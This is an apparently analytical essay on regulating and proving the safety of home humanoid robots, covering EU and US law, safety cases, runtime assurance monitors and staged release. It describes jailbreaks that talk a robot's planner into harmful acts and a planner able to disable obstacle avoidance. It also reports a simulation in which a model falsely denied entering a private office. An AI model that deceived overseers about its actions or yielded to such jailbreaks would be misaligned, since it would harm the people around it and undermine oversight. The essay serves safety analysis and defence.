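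In principle, a machine manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. An online guide, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, correctly describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. But unless the Commission acts early, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the new AI requirements. 1X plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027, so its NEO robot could arrive in European homes during that period.

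Even after August 2028, the requirements will cover a robot only if its AI counts as high-risk. There are two conditions:

- The AI must be a safety component, or must itself be the regulated product. The amended definition of a safety component includes one whose failure or malfunction endangers people. A planner that pulls chairs away seems to qualify, although the manufacturer might say that it worked as designed and someone misused it.
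- The product must belong to a class for which the law requires an outside assessment. If the robot's only declared safety functions are conventional ones, such as a stop circuit and force limits, the manufacturer could argue that this condition isn't met.

A robot that counts as a household appliance would come under the radio-equipment rules, where the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to high-risk AI. But according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, a product doesn't need an outside assessment merely because it contains high-risk AI, if its own product law lets the manufacturer rely on approved standards instead.

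Existing designs are also exempt from the new requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units until it significantly changes the design. For a robot under the radio-equipment rules, the exemption would then depend on whether a new planner, sent overnight as an update, counts as a significant change. On safety grounds it should, because changing the planner nearly doubled the harm that got past one guardrail in the October tests.

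Manufacturers also lack approved standards, so they have no official test for showing that a robot resists jailbreaks. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. But this requirement targets large-scale risks, and a developer could meet it without connecting the model to a robot.

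### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software and connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell such products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

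From December 2027, manufacturers selling in the EU must by law handle reports of security flaws and fix the flaws without delay. This requirement would have helped when Unitree stopped replying to researchers who had reported a Bluetooth flaw.

The guest used no password, radio or software flaw. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a lawyer could argue that a planner has such a weakness if it treats a real situation as a game because someone says it is one. But the guest had permission to talk to the robot, so requirements about unauthorised access may not help unless the manufacturer has defined what guests may ask for.

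The amendments confirm that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. A regulator should therefore check whether the declaration covers jailbreaks or only hacking. Otherwise, a company could satisfy both laws with a robot that has excellent encryption but a planner that is easy to jailbreak.

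### Who would have to pay in Europe

The guest would be liable in most countries for deliberately or carelessly causing the injury. But the guest may have no money or insurance, so the mother might also want to claim against the manufacturer.

The revised Product Liability Directive makes that easier. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product. The mother would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless.

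A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. If a requirement to resist malicious attempts applies to the planner, violating that requirement would strongly support the mother's claim. A company could therefore have to pay for violating a vague safety requirement even if no regulator enforces it.

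The guest's part in the injury wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the mother. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains liable for all of it but can try to recover some of the money from that person. Compensation can fall if the injured person was also at fault, so a guest injured after telling the robot to throw him a knife would have a much weaker claim than the mother.

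The supplier of a defective language model may also be liable, since it made a component, and so may the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The owner isn't liable under the directive but might be under national negligence law, for example after giving a drunk guest full control of the robot.

The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the robot. Many countries allow this defence, but it would be hard to use for a jailbreak after several years of published research. Evidence would be a bigger problem for the mother, because the manufacturer holds the logs. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose them and presume a defect if it refuses. Keeping no record of spoken requests protects the family's privacy, but makes it harder for anyone, including the manufacturer, to prove what the guest said.

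### Recalls and lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, a company can sell a home robot without federal safety approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mainly after products reach the market. It can seek a recall, ban a dangerous product, or set a mandatory standard if voluntary ones don't work well enough. Companies must report to the commission, normally within 24 hours, when they have information suggesting that a defect could seriously hurt people.

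The CPSC enforces the reporting duty. Its website announces a civil penalty in 2026 against a treadmill company that failed to report a fall hazard immediately. A robot company that learned of several falls like the mother's would have the same duty. But if it regards each fall as customer misuse rather than a defect, it may decide it has nothing to report. The commission could prevent this by stating that a repeatable jailbreak with a dangerous result counts as a possible defect.

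There appears to be no federal or state law that sets safety requirements specifically for humanoids in homes. The most direct federal action on humanoids is the Federal Communications Commission's July 2026 ban on imports of new foreign-made ones, which it imposed on national security grounds, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. The ban may keep some easily hacked robots out of American homes, but a robot built in the United States could be just as easy to jailbreak.

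The mother could sue under state law, which varies. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk without making the product too expensive or much less useful. In those courts, guardrail tests would be important evidence. In the October comparison, a simple check on the text of requests prevented much of the harm with few false alarms, and her lawyer could ask why the robot lacked one. A guardrail that blocks most ordinary chores would be a poor candidate for a reasonable alternative.

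The manufacturer would probably argue that the guest's deliberate act was the real cause of the injury. That defence is weaker if the company should have foreseen this kind of misuse. A company that advertises its robot as safe around guests would also find it hard to convince a jury that it never expected a guest to misuse it.

### Objections to early rules

Manufacturers can reasonably object that the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. A requirement to check written plans, for example, would make little sense for Helix 02, which passes numbers between its networks. This is a good reason to regulate results rather than designs. A rule could require testers to try to make the robot perform a set of harmful tasks and measure how often harm follows, whatever software it uses. The testers would have to change the wording of their requests regularly, or companies would train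 their robots to pass the test.

Another objection is cost, especially for small companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates, demands too much of high-risk systems, and has gained little from the amendments except time. She is criticising the Act in general, not its effect on robots. Companies shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice, and moving machinery to a single law should help with that. But testing can be affordable. A $1 million programme spread over 10,000 robots would add $100 to the price of each $20,000 machine.

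Companies can also point out that they know of no serious injury caused by a humanoid, but this is weak evidence because so few are in homes. A sensible early rule would require companies to report injuries and near misses to a public body, because reporting costs little and would show which stricter rules are worth having.

The most serious objection to strict rules is that they could make robots refuse too much. A company that pays for every harmful act but not for needless refusals has an incentive to make its robot overcautious. Regulators can reduce this incentive by limiting both kinds of error and testing for them together. For example, a robot that never pulls a chair away from anyone should still fail if it won't bring one to a man who can't stand.

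## What a convincing safety case would have to show

Even without an official test to pass, a manufacturer can give reasons to believe its robot is safe enough to live with. Railways and nuclear plants do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends the same approach for robots, so that developers tie their evidence to explicit claims instead of just reporting benchmark scores.

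A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the robot won't scald anyone." An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why together they support it, and evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a case for a coding agent, also records "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim. For example, if the robot measures the temperature of the lid and not the tea, a perfect record of temperature checks is very little evidence that the tea won't scald someone.

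### A safety case for a cup of tea

An 82-year-old woman who uses a walking frame asks her home humanoid for tea, and the robot carries it from the kitchen to her armchair. She needs the help because she can't hold a mug and the frame at once, but the tea can scald her even if the robot never touches her. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids delivering coffee to care-home residents in 2036. The top claim for her robot could have two parts:

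1. With this hardware and software, the robot causes less than one serious injury per 500,000 deliveries when it carries up to 250 ml of tea, no hotter than 60 °C and in a lidded cup, to a seated adult on the same floor.
2. No request, sign or network intrusion can get the robot to exceed its limits on temperature, volume, speed and force during the delivery.

The first part of the claim is a rate because it covers accidents, but the second covers attacks, which have no predictable rate, so it is a limit. The claim also depends on its conditions. Liquid at 60 °C takes roughly five seconds to burn adult skin badly, which gives the woman a little time to pull a wet sleeve away, whereas tea straight from the kettle gives her almost none. If she asks for an open mug upstairs, the claim no longer covers the errand.

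| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body: the robot keeps the cup level, doesn't fall on her, and can put the cup down after any single fault | Thousands of deliveries to a dummy, some with a motor, camera or battery deliberately disabled | A head-injury figure for NEO without test conditions, and no published fall rate |
| Planner: the robot brings the right drink to the right person and reacts when someone moves | Deliveries in many unfamiliar homes, with hazards counted separately from failures | Simulations, chore trials and tests on other robots |
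| Security: nobody can get the robot past its limits | Attacks by outsiders on the finished product | Attacks on other robots and on planners, but none published on a home humanoid |
| Supervision: someone learns quickly of a failure and can stop the robot | Timed drills, complete logs and injury reports | Company statements about remote operators |

Of all the evidence a safety case needs, engineers best understand how to gather evidence about the robot's body. Feng and colleagues suggest deliberately causing faults, then measuring how often the robot recovers by itself and how long recovery takes.

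There is some evidence on how the planner could choose a route. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a system that maps the home as places joined by paths, and gives each path a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot gets through. The system can look for the route with the highest overall probability. Three stretches of clear hallway at 0.99 each give 0.99³, or about 0.97, which is better than a short cut through a cluttered kitchen at 0.95. Software then checks the plan's chance of success before the robot sets off. The researchers tried this on a wheeled robot in a home-like setting, where it detoured, asked people to move or waited when no route was safe enough. But Stefanakos gives no failure rates, and choosing a safe route is only one part of a task such as delivering tea.

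Written tests of the planner are weak evidence on their own. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot in it, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so 30% does not estimate how often this would happen in a real home. The gap between the written and simulated results is still a good reason to require tests in which the planner controls a simulated robot.

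According to the worked example for the coding agent, a full safety case looks achievable if the company adds certain controls and gets good test results. That prospect justifies paying for more work, but the example doesn't include an argument that the agent is ready to use. A home humanoid carrying hot tea to frail people is at about the same stage.

### Three million clean hours

If serious injuries happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would have had only a 5% chance:

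e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

To show that the rate is below one serious injury per million hours, a company needs three million hours without a serious injury. If one occurs, it needs about 4.7 million hours.

Ten thousand robots working four hours a day in people's homes would log three million hours in 75 days, but the families would be taking the risk that the test is supposed to measure. A hundred robots running 20 hours a day in test houses would need 1,500 days, or just over four years. Agility's filing shows three robots at its flagship customer, according to Nexithon Technologies. At 20 hours a day, those three would take 137 years.

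Even a rate of one serious injury per million hours would mean about 15 a year across 10,000 homes. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what happens without the robot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments among the types developers use. Here the natural comparison is with the woman carrying the tea herself, with one hand on the frame.

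The hours also have to include enough hot-drink deliveries to people like the woman in the armchair. At two hot drinks a day, three million hours would include 1.5 million deliveries, enough to support the figure of one injury per 500,000 deliveries. But if only a tenth of the homes have an older person, 150,000 of those deliveries are relevant to her, and the bound for people like her is one injury per 50,000.

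A good lid and a temperature limit can make the test much shorter:

P(serious injury) = P(spill on a person) × P(serious injury, given a spill)

If at most one spill in 100 would cause a serious injury, the company only has to show that the robot spills on people less than once in 5,000 deliveries. That takes 15,000 clean deliveries instead of 1.5 million. The company would need separate burn tests to support the 1-in-100 figure and would also have to account for falls and other injuries. Still, it could finish this part of the testing in a laboratory before any family took part.

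A clean record can be misleading for other reasons. If only half of all injuries are reported, the bound doubles to 6/N. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that cautious operators or chance can explain a lack of recorded harm. Robots with the same software also don't fail independently. In December 2023, two Waymo self-driving cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes because both misjudged how it would move.

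### Why the calculation fails for attacks

The 3/N formula applies to the requests people made during the test, but an attacker looks for one that nobody made. Suppose one request in a billion would get the robot to tip tea over someone. If 10,000 households each make 40 requests a day, that request would turn up by accident about once every seven years. An attacker who finds it can use it immediately and share it with other owners, and 75 days of testing without an incident would not have revealed the danger.

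Updates cause a different problem, because they change the system the company tested. If the company replaces the planner every month, 10,000 robots log only 1.2 million hours on each version. Even if nobody gets hurt, the lowest upper bound those hours can support is 3 / 1.2 million, or 2.5 serious injuries per million hours. With weekly updates, the bound is almost 11. An attacker may not have to start again after each update, since Ma and colleagues report that some attacks that alter the robot's surroundings work across models and software versions.

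More hours won't fix any of this. The company needs evidence that still holds when the planner is doing exactly what an attacker wants.

### Treating the planner as untrusted

Runtime assurance provides this kind of evidence by limiting what the planner can make the robot do. The company assumes that the planner may issue any command, and puts a small, checkable layer between it and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, as a monitor, a simple backup controller and a switch. In a fighter aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the untrusted part, as the planner is in the robot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls it and pulls it up.

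For the cup of tea, the layer could work like this:

1. The planner and the VLA propose the next movement.
2. The monitor calculates whether the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards, such as standing still with the cup on a table.
3. If it could, the switch lets the movement through.
4. If it couldn't, the backup controller takes over and puts the cup down.

The monitor can use control barrier functions for speed and distance, so its limits hold regardless of what anyone says to the robot. It is also small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, which nobody can yet do with a vision-language-action model.

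Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out what such a layer has to do for the guarantee to hold with any planner. At each step, the layer uses its own observations to draw up a set of permitted actions. The robot may take only actions from that set, and otherwise switches to its fallback. Then

P(safety violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

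where ᾱₜ is the highest chance that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η is the chance that the engineers' proof about the fallback doesn't hold. Nothing in the formula refers to the planner, so the bound stays the same if the company updates the planner or an attacker takes it over mid-task.

However, the formula requires a very low error rate at each step. A two-minute delivery with ten checks a second has 1,200 steps. To keep the total below one in 500,000, the chance of error at each step must be under about one in 600 million, even if η is zero. A deterministic monitor can avoid random mistakes of its own, but its measurements of the room can still be wrong.

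The planner must also have no way to reach the motors without going through the monitor. The Go2 robot dog failed this condition because its planner could switch off obstacle avoidance. A monitor that shares a computer with the planner also fails if an intruder can take over that computer.

A layer that judges proposals one at a time is also more likely to approve something unsafe the more often the planner tries. If the layer wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, Wan and colleagues calculate that the chance of an unsafe approval reaches 40% after ten independent tries and 92% after 50. This can happen without an attack, because planners routinely try again after a rejection. Fixing the set of permitted actions before looking at the proposals avoids the problem.

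The fallback is harder for a humanoid than for an aircraft. Stopping can hurt someone, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alternatives such as retreating, putting the load down safely or handing control to a person. A two-legged robot relies on a balance controller even to put down a cup, and in Helix 02 that controller is itself a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) offer a partial solution in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, which proves that checks made while the machine is running can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. The checks still need an accurate prediction of what the machine will do next, which is difficult to make for a robot walking with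 a full cup.

### When harm depends on meaning

Some older people have a swallowing disorder and can choke on ordinary tea, so a carer thickens their drinks. If the robot mistakenly brings a woman with this disorder her husband's unthickened tea, she could choke even though, as with the bottle of bleach, every movement was within the limits.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that existing runtime assurance methods focus on things like avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It adds checks on whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable and avoids restricted areas. A home robot could have similar checks, such as comparing a drink with a list of what each person may have, but software would still have to identify the drink and the person.

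Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such check can work:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the chance of permitting something unsafe, and β is the chance of withholding something safe and useful. The third term, δ, measures how well the robot's observations distinguish two situations that need different decisions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If the two cups look identical to the robot, δ is 0. A check that makes a dangerous mistake no more than 1% of the time must then withhold the right drink at least 99% of the time. If a carer adds coloured lids that raise δ to 0.95, that minimum drops to 4%. A more intelligent planner with the same observations can't lower the minimum.

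### Guardrails, large-scale testing or narrow tasks

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot needs separate safety modules at more than one level. It distinguishes physical safety, sensible decisions, and behaviour that people find predictable and trustworthy. Limits on motion don't account for what an action means, and language models can be too slow to prevent a collision. The paper therefore proposes a "decision gate" that checks plans and an "action gate" that checks movements, neither of which the robot's other software could bypass.

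The gates should also share information. In one of their examples, a child walks towards a robot that is carrying a hot pan. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children might reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. In their design, which would also suit a robot carrying tea, the software converts the danger into a minimum distance. The action gate keeps the pan 1.0 metre from the child, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk, and makes the robot slow down and find somewhere farther away to put the pan. The robot refuses only if it can't keep that distance.

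Kim and colleagues make a good case that a single layer is not enough, but "necessary" is a strong claim for an argument based mainly on examples of failure. They also acknowledge that a guardrail built on a language model may share training data, and therefore blind spots, with the planner. If the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 100 tries and an independent guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 100, a dangerous plan gets through once in 10,000 tries. If shared blind spots make the guardrail miss half of the dangerous plans, one gets through every 200 tries.

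The main alternative is to build safety into the model itself, then test the whole robot on a very large scale. The best argument for this is that harm often depends on meaning, and a model can learn from examples what nobody would think to write as a rule, such as how to hand a cup to someone with a tremor. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, whom Koetsier cites, argues that a company earns trust by showing that it learns from every failure, not by releasing a polished demonstration. iMerit would profit from that approach, but Cass is right about demonstrations. However, large-scale testing takes millions of hours, provides little evidence about attacks, and has to start again when the model changes. Kim and colleagues add that training data rarely contains the worst accidents.

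A third approach is to start with restricted tasks and users. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, with no supported claim, to T5, where the company can maintain a claim as the robot changes. At T1, the robot performs narrow tasks within independent physical limits while a person watches continuously. At T3, it handles a complete task under conditions that the company has tested. The weakest part of the safety evidence sets the level. Each level applies to one robot doing one kind of task in one kind of place, so the same machine could be at T3 for folding towels and T0 for handling hot tea.

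Starting with narrow tasks is the most convincing choice, because it makes the evidence practical to gather. The 15,000 deliveries are enough evidence only for delivering a lidded cup of warm tea. A company can add Kim and colleagues' gates from the beginning and use what it learns to train a better model. But people like the woman with the walking frame, who need the robot most, would be among the last to get it.

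### Releasing the robot in stages

Self-driving cars offer a model for gradual release. Waymo tested its cars with human safety drivers for years before it offered driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Each stage limited where the cars drove and in what conditions.

A robot maker could start by delivering hot tea to a dummy, then cold drinks to adult volunteers with a trained attendant in the room. Next, the attendant would leave. Older people would receive cold drinks before warm ones. If 200 homes took two drinks a day, they would reach 15,000 deliveries in 38 days. Before it starts, the company should publish the conditions for moving to the next stage and the results that would return it to an earlier one, because it will be under pressure to move on once customers are waiting.

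Self-driving cars also show why the fallback needs as much testing as the task. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible fallback, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and regulators said the company hadn't at first shown them the footage of the dragging.

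In 2021, the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Home robots need a similar system even more, because street crashes usually have witnesses, while an older person who lives alone may be the only witness to a fall, or may not remember it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls for standard incident reports and analysis after each accident. Reports should include near misses, which are more common than injuries and so reveal problems sooner. They should also include what *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls "unsafe successes", such as a robot delivering tea on time after reaching across a lit stove.

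### Outside testers, logs, recalls and updates

Outside testers are more likely than a company's own staff to find new ways to misuse the robot, because staff tend to test for the misuse they already expect. The testers need the product that customers will get, enough time, and permission to publish once the company has had a chance to fix what they find. They should report how much work the first successful attack took and the worst physical result they achieved, since a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts measures neither.

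The most useful test may be for testers to replace the planner with their own program, rather than jailbreak it, and try to make the robot scald, crush or trap a dummy. If they fail with complete control of the planner, someone who only talks to it should find it even harder. This would test the second part of the top claim directly, but not whether the robot brings the right drink. To test that, testers still need to try to mislead the planner.

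Investigators need good logs after an accident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording the software versions, the task, the relevant observations, the proposed and executed actions, any human intervention and the exact times. Investigators can't rely on the planner's own account alone. In 62 of 100 runs of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, the model Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

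But detailed logs record people's private lives. A legal article on Mondaq describes an imagined case in which a robot cuts a child's face. The family's lawyers request its data and discover that the robot has been filming the child's bedroom. A reasonable compromise would be to keep encrypted logs on the robot and delete them after a few weeks, but preserve them automatically after a fall, a hard contact or an emergency stop.

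When a report reveals a dangerous fault, the company needs to act quickly. If ten thousand robots each carry two hot drinks a day, a two-day delay would mean 40,000 more deliveries. The company should be able to disable hot drinks on every robot while leaving the other chores available, and each robot should put down what it is carrying before the change takes effect. The channel that sends this command should only be able to remove abilities, because otherwise an intruder who got into it could switch dangerous ones on.

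The company should also release updates in stages. If 100 robots try a new planner for a week, they make 1,400 hot-drink deliveries. A week without spills shows only that they happen in fewer than about one in 470 deliveries, so the trial would catch a gross fault but not a rare one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends working out which claims each change affects and repeating the tests behind them, and warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score has improved. If the limits on heat, speed and force are in a separate layer that hasn't changed, the evidence for them still applies.

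Security fixes can't always wait for a week's trial, because attackers may already be using the flaw. The company should therefore release them separately from changes to the robot's behaviour, so that it can fix a flaw overnight without also sending an untested planner to 10,000 households.
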